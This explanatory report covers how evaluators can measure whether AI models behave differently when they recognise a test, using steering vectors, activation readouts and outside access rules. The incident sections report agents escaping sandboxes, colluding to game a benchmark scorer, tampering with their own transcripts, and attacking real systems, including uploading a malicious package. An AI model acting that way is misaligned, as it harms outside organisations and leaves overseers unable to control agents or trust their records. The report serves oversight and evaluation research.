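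If Anthropic had never disclosed the first version, an outside tester who sent typical requests would probably have missed it. If 0.03% of requests trigger a safeguard, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. A tester who concentrated on AI development might have noticed that Fable 5 did worse there than on equally hard programming tasks. But they couldn't have told from the answers alone whether the model lacked the skill, was deliberately underperforming or had been altered by its developer. They would have been even less likely to distinguish a steering vector from a modified prompt.

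A tester with access to the weights might still have missed the steering vector, because it can be part of the system that runs the model rather than the model itself. To detect it, the tester would have needed to read activations while that system handled a restricted request, or to see Anthropic's documents. In this case, the system card was more informative than most technical tests would have been.

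The silent version could also have distorted capability evaluations. Anyone who used the public interface to measure how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research would have been testing a weakened model, and might have underestimated the underlying model. When the system openly switches to Opus, evaluators can exclude those answers. Users of the silent version also could not tell which answers to check for side effects, such as the weakened refusals that steering vectors with harmless purposes have caused in other models.

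### Transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done (Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work but accepted free use of its models for experiments, worth around $400,000 (METR, 2026).

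Investigators learned a lot from the transcripts about what the agents did. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. They had a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days looking for ways to make the scorer accept it. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

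The agents had also interfered with the evidence. Henry quotes METR's finding that they did extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them. METR found successful tampering in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of it was minor, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. The agents' belief that they would be scored had therefore made the black-box evidence less reliable. A record of activations, kept where the agents couldn't reach it, would have been much harder for them to edit.

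Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report mentions activations or interpretability, according to Henry. The investigators couldn't query the main model at all, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. So even some black-box methods were unavailable, such as asking the model follow-up questions or rerunning it from a point in a transcript with different evidence to see whether it would still attack. The investigators could establish what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but they couldn't experiment on the main model to test whether those reasons had led to the attack.

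The incident also doesn't show that monitoring written reasoning fails. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the attack. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor wasn't running at the time. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what the monitor needed to find.

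### Anthropic's inquiry into its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described how Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required hacking a fictional target and finding a hidden piece of text. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

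At first, Anthropic regarded these incidents mainly as operational failures. Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, so the company concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. By then it had found a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others of similar severity.

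The most worrying incident involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database. To test whether Mythos 5 could tell that the systems were real, Anthropic showed the results of its actions to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

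Anthropic then edited the transcript to add signs that the internet was real, just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, and ran the model again. The model mentioned that possibility in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs. If the attack had depended on the model's belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The model gave up its original way of uploading the package only when a line in the transcript stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of runs.

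This experiment has the same aim as steering a model away from the belief that it is in a test, but it changes the evidence instead of the activations, so it avoids pushing the activations into an unnatural state. However, the model may keep misbehaving because the earlier transcript already contains misbehaviour. Anthropic found signs of this effect. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

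Direct questions gave less consistent evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

The researchers also read the model's activations with natural language autoencoders and a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. They treated agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence. The readouts "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. In another incident, they weakly suggested that an unreleased research model had rationalised the evidence so that it could continue the task.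 Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The company trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than readouts, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

Anthropic therefore changed its explanation mostly because of black-box experiments, with some support from measurements of the model's internals. Its biggest advantage over the investigators at OpenAI was that it could run the model again. The reruns were good evidence that Mythos 5's stated belief was not the main reason for its actions. They couldn't establish what the model believed at the time, and the internal readouts were too weak to do so.

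The explanation was different in the third incident, where Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. Steering it away from the belief that it was in a simulation would not have fixed the problem, which was its belief that it was allowed to attack.

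Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents. A new monitor that reads written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the other two. It missed Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This miss is some of the best evidence from a real incident for Lindsey's concern about black-box monitoring. But other monitors did better without reading activations the way a verbalizer does. Anthropic's new live monitors caught these behaviours reliably, and the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks.

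AISI faced the same question after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees.

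Anthropic had not anticipated the incidents in its pre-release tests, so it built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true in the replication, so the results don't show what these models would do if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

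## Designing and reporting an evaluation that accounts for feedback

Many steering experiments and readouts don't rule out a rival explanation because nobody ran the necessary comparison. An evaluator can avoid some of these gaps by planning comparisons in advance. To learn whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, the evaluator can measure the unsteered model, steer it alongside controls, check whether it noticed the steering, look for the same result with another method, and then repeat the main comparisons on the version that people will use.

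The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, distinguishes between internal and external validity. An evaluation has internal validity if its results are accurate within the test setting, and external validity if they are a fair proxy for behaviour outside it. Steering a model to be less aware that it is being tested is meant to improve external validity, but it can reduce internal validity by disturbing the model in other ways. Most of the steps guard against this.

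### Start without steering

The evaluator first runs every task on the unsteered model and records its outputs, written reasoning and activations. These runs provide both the black-box result and the first readouts. The model is also in a more ordinary state during these runs than during any steered run.

The steered runs should use the same prompts as the unsteered runs. Yang and colleagues did this for all their measures of side effects, subtracting each steered score from the unsteered model's score on identical prompts. New prompts might be more tempting or more difficult, and the difference would look like an effect of steering.

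Before seeing any steered results, the evaluator should write down what counts as misbehaviour, what counts as a garbled answer, and which result would count against releasing the model. These criteria are easy to adjust afterwards without noticing. Whoever grades the transcripts shouldn't know which ones came from steered runs.

### Steer at several strengths, with controls

A steering vector depends on the prompts used to build it, so the evaluator should build at least two from differently worded prompts and publish the wording. Rebuilding each vector from a different selection of examples is another check that takes little effort. If the result changes a great deal, it reflects the choice of examples more than the model.

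The evaluator also has to choose how strongly to steer, preferably using prompts that are not in the final test. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the same English prompts they scored it on, and acknowledge that this may have made the results somewhat optimistic. The prompts used to choose the strength should still resemble the test prompts. In Yang and colleagues' smaller model, a difference-of-averages vector kept only 46% of its overall benefit when the prompts were in languages other than English, while a written prompt kept all of its benefit.

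The evaluator should try at least three steering strengths, because an effect can grow, disappear or reverse as the strength changes. The evaluator should also steer the opposite way to check whether the effect depends on the direction. Qwen3 carried out more harmful tasks whichever way Abdelnabi and Salem steered it, which made general disturbance a more plausible explanation than the direction itself. In contrast, Yang and colleagues found that some weak vectors improved scores on unrelated tasks and that reversing them removed or reversed the gains, so the direction itself seemed to be responsible.

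Control vectors need to be the same size as the awareness vector and applied at the same layers and tokens. They should represent unrelated concepts, like those Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, and at least one should test the main rival explanation, such as reduced suspicion of users.

At each setting, the evaluator also checks coherence, general ability and refusals of plainly harmful requests. These checks need not take a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues ran the less demanding benchmarks for all 500 concepts they studied and the more demanding ones for only 50.

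The misbehaviour rate depends on whether garbled answers are counted. If 60 of 1,000 steered runs contain misbehaviour and 200 are garbled, the rate is 6% of all runs but 7.5% of the coherent ones. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs all three counts to compare this setting with another.

### How much of the change is due to the concept

Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of unsteered runs, in 6% when the evaluator inhibits test awareness, and in 3% under control vectors. Compared with the unsteered model, the rate has risen by 4 percentage points. But steering with an irrelevant vector also raised it by 1 point, so the concept accounts for only about 3:

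effect of the concept = rate with awareness inhibited − rate under control vectors

= 6% − 3% = 3 points

The corrected estimate of how often the model would misbehave without the awareness is 2% + 3 points = 5%, instead of 6%. This estimate holds only if the vector removed the model's belief and changed nothing else that affects its behaviour. The subtraction also assumes that the general disturbance is the same size for both kinds of vector.

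Rates this low need many runs. With n runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For 6% and 3% with 1,000 runs each, this is about 0.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. With 200 runs each, it extends from about −1 to 7, and the evaluator couldn't rule out that the concept had no effect. The real uncertainty is larger still if many runs share a scenario, because their results tend to be alike. Adding scenarios therefore helps more than repeating the same ones.

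The average for the controls can also hide one that had a large effect. Suppose five control vectors give rates of 2%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 6%. Their average is 3%, as in the example, but one of them had as large an effect as the awareness vector. The evaluator should report each control separately and find out what the unusual one did.

### Ask whether the model noticed

A model that notices the steering may suspect a test, so the evaluator should ask the model whether it detects any interference. This should happen in separate runs, because the question would alert the model during the safety test. The evaluator should also ask the question in unsteered runs and in runs with control vectors. If the model reports interference in 30% of steered runs and 28% of unsteered ones, its reports contain almost no information about the steering.

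The evaluator can also search the written reasoning from the safety test for remarks about odd or intrusive thoughts. Finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't detect the steering, because models often deny injections that their activations register. If the model reports the steering, the evaluator can try a weaker vector or rely more on changes to the prompt.

### Look for the same result by another route

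A single readout can respond to the topic of a conversation rather than the model's belief about it, so a finding needs support from a second readout that works differently. A probe and a verbalizer are a better pair than two probes built from the same prompts. The evaluator should compare them on unsteered runs, because steering can change a reading directly at the layer where the readout operates. The report should include how often the two agreed and how often they would have agreed by chance.

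The evaluator can also change the prompt instead of steering the activations. This means rewriting the task to look more like real use, while keeping the same opportunity to misbehave, and checking whether the misbehaviour rate changes. Steering and rewriting have different weaknesses, so the two results together are more informative than either alone.

| Misbehaviour when steered against awareness, compared with controls | Misbehaviour with a more realistic prompt | Most plausible interpretation |
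|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Recognising the test was holding misbehaviour back |
| Rises | No change | The vector reduced caution as well, or the new prompt still looked like a test |
| No change | Rises | The steering was too weak or later layers offset it, or the new prompt was more tempting |
| No change | No change | Recognition had little effect on these tasks, or neither method removed it |

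Awareness readings help distinguish between the explanations in the last three rows. For example, if the readings stay high after the rewrite, the new prompt probably still looked like a test.

### From flagged turns to aware turns

The proportion of turns that a readout flags is not the proportion in which the model recognised the test. Some flags are false, and the readout misses some turns in which the model was aware. If the evaluator knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

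flagged = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × false positive rate

which rearranges to

true = (flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Estimating the true prevalence of aware turns from a readout's flag rate requires knowing what share of aware turns the readout catches. Suppose a readout flags 7% of turns and has a false positive rate of 0.5%, figures close to Anthropic's for Mythos Preview. If it catches 80% of aware turns, the true prevalence is 6.5/79.5, or about 8%. If it catches only 40%, the prevalence is 6.5/39.5, or about 16%.

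Sensitivity is usually the least certain number in the formula. The evaluator can estimate it on turns where the model states that it is in a test, or on a planted-flaw model that marks the tests it recognises. Either estimate may be too high, because stated awareness is probably easier to detect than unstated awareness. The report should therefore give the prevalence for a range of sensitivities.

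The false positive rate may also be wrong for audits if it was measured on ordinary coding sessions, which cover different subjects. If the rate in audits were 4%, the estimate at 80% sensitivity would fall from about 8% to 3/76, or about 4%. The evaluator should therefore measure false positives on many real conversations about subjects similar to those in audits. Even if a readout flags none of 300 such turns, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%.

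### Keep some readouts in reserve

If a developer uses every readout to train or select its models, none is left to serve as an independent check. Evaluators already accept this reasoning for test questions. The Code's examples of good practice include keeping test data out of training, partly by respecting canary strings, which are distinctive markers that let developers find and exclude test material. Readouts and the prompts behind them need the same protection.

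Selecting a model by a measurement can be enough to bias that measurement. If a developer compares 20 equally bad versions of a model using a readout with normally distributed errors, the best-scoring version will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than the average purely by luck. A second readout that wasn't used to choose the version would not have this bias if its errors were independent of the first readout's.

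The developer should record every use of any readout it hasn't held back, including informal uses such as checking a deception score before and after changing the training data. The record can be a short note of which readout someone used, on which model version, when, and what changed afterwards. Without it, an outside reader can't tell whether a low score is a finding about the model or the result of selecting for low scores.

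An outside evaluator is well placed to hold a readout in reserve, because the developer can't optimise against a tool it has never seen. The Code partly supports this, since developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. At FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described technical methods that go further, allowing an audit without the developer sharing the model or the auditor sharing the tests.

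The evaluator still needs to recheck a reserved readout's error rates on each new model, because ordinary training can make it less accurate.

### Test the version that people will use

Later training can change how a model responds to a steering vector, so the evaluator should repeat at least the unsteered baseline, the awareness vector and the controls on the final version. Repeating the whole search over steering strengths would be better, but these three conditions are usually enough to tell whether the earlier result still holds.

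The final version includes anything the developer adds when it runs the model. If the developer steers the public model, as Anthropic originally planned to do for some requests to Claude Fable 5, the repeat's baseline should include that steering. Any experimental vector then adds to the deployed one, and the two together may have a different effect from either alone. It would also be useful to test the model with the deployed steering off, to measure what that steering does.

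The Code requires something similar for evaluations in general. Tests must match the model's expected use, including its tools and supporting software. Developers must also consider how far their safeguards work as planned and how likely those safeguards are to become more or less effective.

### Who can run these tests

Someone with only ordinary access to a model can measure the unsteered baseline, rewrite the prompts and repeat both steps on the released version. The other steps need access to the model's internals, so usually only the developer of a leading commercial model can currently carry out the whole procedure on it.

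Time is also a constraint. One baseline, one awareness vector at three strengths and five controls at each strength make 19 conditions, or 19,000 runs at 1,000 per condition. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A computer can finish thousands of short runs in that time, but people also need to build the vectors, fix faults and read transcripts.

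In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, made three proposals for giving outside evaluators more access.

One proposal is that evaluators should receive, at minimum, the model's raw written reasoning, its tools and its intermediate activations. Evaluators should also be able to fine-tune the model and test versions with fewer safeguards. This access would allow most of the measurements in the procedure, but not the steering.

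One proposal for steering is the steerable endpoint. An endpoint lets an evaluator send requests to a model on the developer's servers, and a steerable one would also let the evaluator reduce the model's awareness of being tested. A developer that used such steering in its own safety tests would have to offer a steerable endpoint, but it would not need to share the model's weights.

The remaining proposal is that if a developer's own tests relied on some kind of access, outside evaluators should get something that works equally well. The developer could refuse if it showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative would do the same job.

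To run the full procedure, an outside evaluator would need a steerable endpoint that lets them supply vectors and vary their strength. If the endpoint offered only the developer's awareness vector at a fixed strength, the evaluator could check the developer's calculations but not its choice of controls.

Parity could also slightly discourage companies from doing this kind of research, because a developer that never steered its models would not have to let outsiders steer them. The proposed minimum reduces this problem because it would apply whatever the developer did internally.

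Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. It also argues that activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs, but this is less certain than it sounds because training can easily make a probe unreliable. The case for access doesn't depend on that claim, because outsiders can't check a steering result without being able to steer the model.

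*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls more broadly for third parties to verify developers' safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. For a white-box evaluation, that information could include the record of how the developer had used each readout, which even full access to the finished model would not reveal.

### What the EU Code requires

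The Code comes closest to requiring this kind of access. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and written reasoning. (Logits are the raw scores from which the model picks its next token.) They must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and requires enough computing power for repeat runs.

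These terms also apply to independent outside evaluators. A developer must appoint some unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The words "as appropriate" leave a lot of room. In the Code's glossary, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to three levels of access:

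| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2, state of the art | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3, more innovative | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

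On this reading, a developer could sometimes comply without giving outsiders access to any activations. Only AL3 clearly covers the whole procedure. Charnock and colleagues devised this mapping themselves, and they expect the standards to change. Apollo Research and AVERI suggest that governments could issue guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access. The people who led the drafting also wanted the EU's AI Office to keep providing guidance, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

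The Code is voluntary, but a developer that rejects it must still show some other way that it meets its obligations under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the rules, including by requesting access to models.

### What California and New York require

The two American laws deal with disclosure and don't specify how much access evaluators must have. *California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators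 took part. A developer could truthfully report that outside evaluators had only sent the model questions.

New York's RAISE Act is almost the same in these respects. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The wording differs slightly, since the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits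 them.

Under both laws, giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so giving outside evaluators early access doesn't trigger the release report. Both laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer defines that term in its own framework. Neither law specifies whether adding a steering vector counts. A developer can redact details to protect trade secrets or security if it describes and justifies the redaction where possible and keeps the full text for five years.

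Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These can include deception by a model, but both laws exclude deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers would therefore not have to report an incident if a steered model deceived its evaluators in such a test, though the finding could still belong in the summary of risk assessments.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the California law does not require outside verification or set a minimum standard for companies' commitments. In principle, a developer could publish a framework that promised almost nothing and then comply with it. Transparency still has some value, because a reader who learns that no outsider saw the activations can give the developer's readouts less weight. ARI pointed to bills in Illinois and Michigan that would require audits.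 Illinois has since passed a law requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026.

### Security, intellectual property and cost

Deeper access gives an attacker more to steal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a Google-funded report for RUSI, a British defence research institute, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It lists seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. Most of these could happen even if the evaluator is not malicious, since a state-backed hacker could target a small testing organisation instead of the developer.

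Charnock and colleagues also worry that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They think developers can probably manage these risks with measures already common in other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, confidentiality agreements, and supervised rooms for sensitive documents. Apollo Research has also pointed to secure rooms as a way to prevent theft during white-box audits. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers match their controls to the type of access rather than refuse access, and they assign some of the responsibility to evaluators.

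Steering can weaken a model's refusals, so anyone who took over a steerable endpoint might be able to use it as a jailbreak. To reduce that risk, the developer could limit the strength of the steering vectors, log each one and open the endpoint only during the evaluation. It could also expose less about the model by returning scores from a readout instead of raw activations, but the outside evaluator would then depend on the developer's readout and couldn't keep a separate one in reserve. Secure computing methods might eventually remove that trade-off, although Charnock and colleagues caution that they must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

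Part of the cost is staff time, because someone at the company has to build the interface, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and adopting standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything from scratch. A company that already steers its own models in safety tests has done much of the technical work, and the added expense is mainly in making its tools safe for outsiders to use.

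An evaluator might also start with a small trial that runs the baseline, one awareness vector and a few controls on a limited set of scenarios. The full range of steering strengths would then be tested only if the awareness vector had a larger effect than the controls. A small trial can miss a modest effect, so the report should state the smallest change the trial could have detected.
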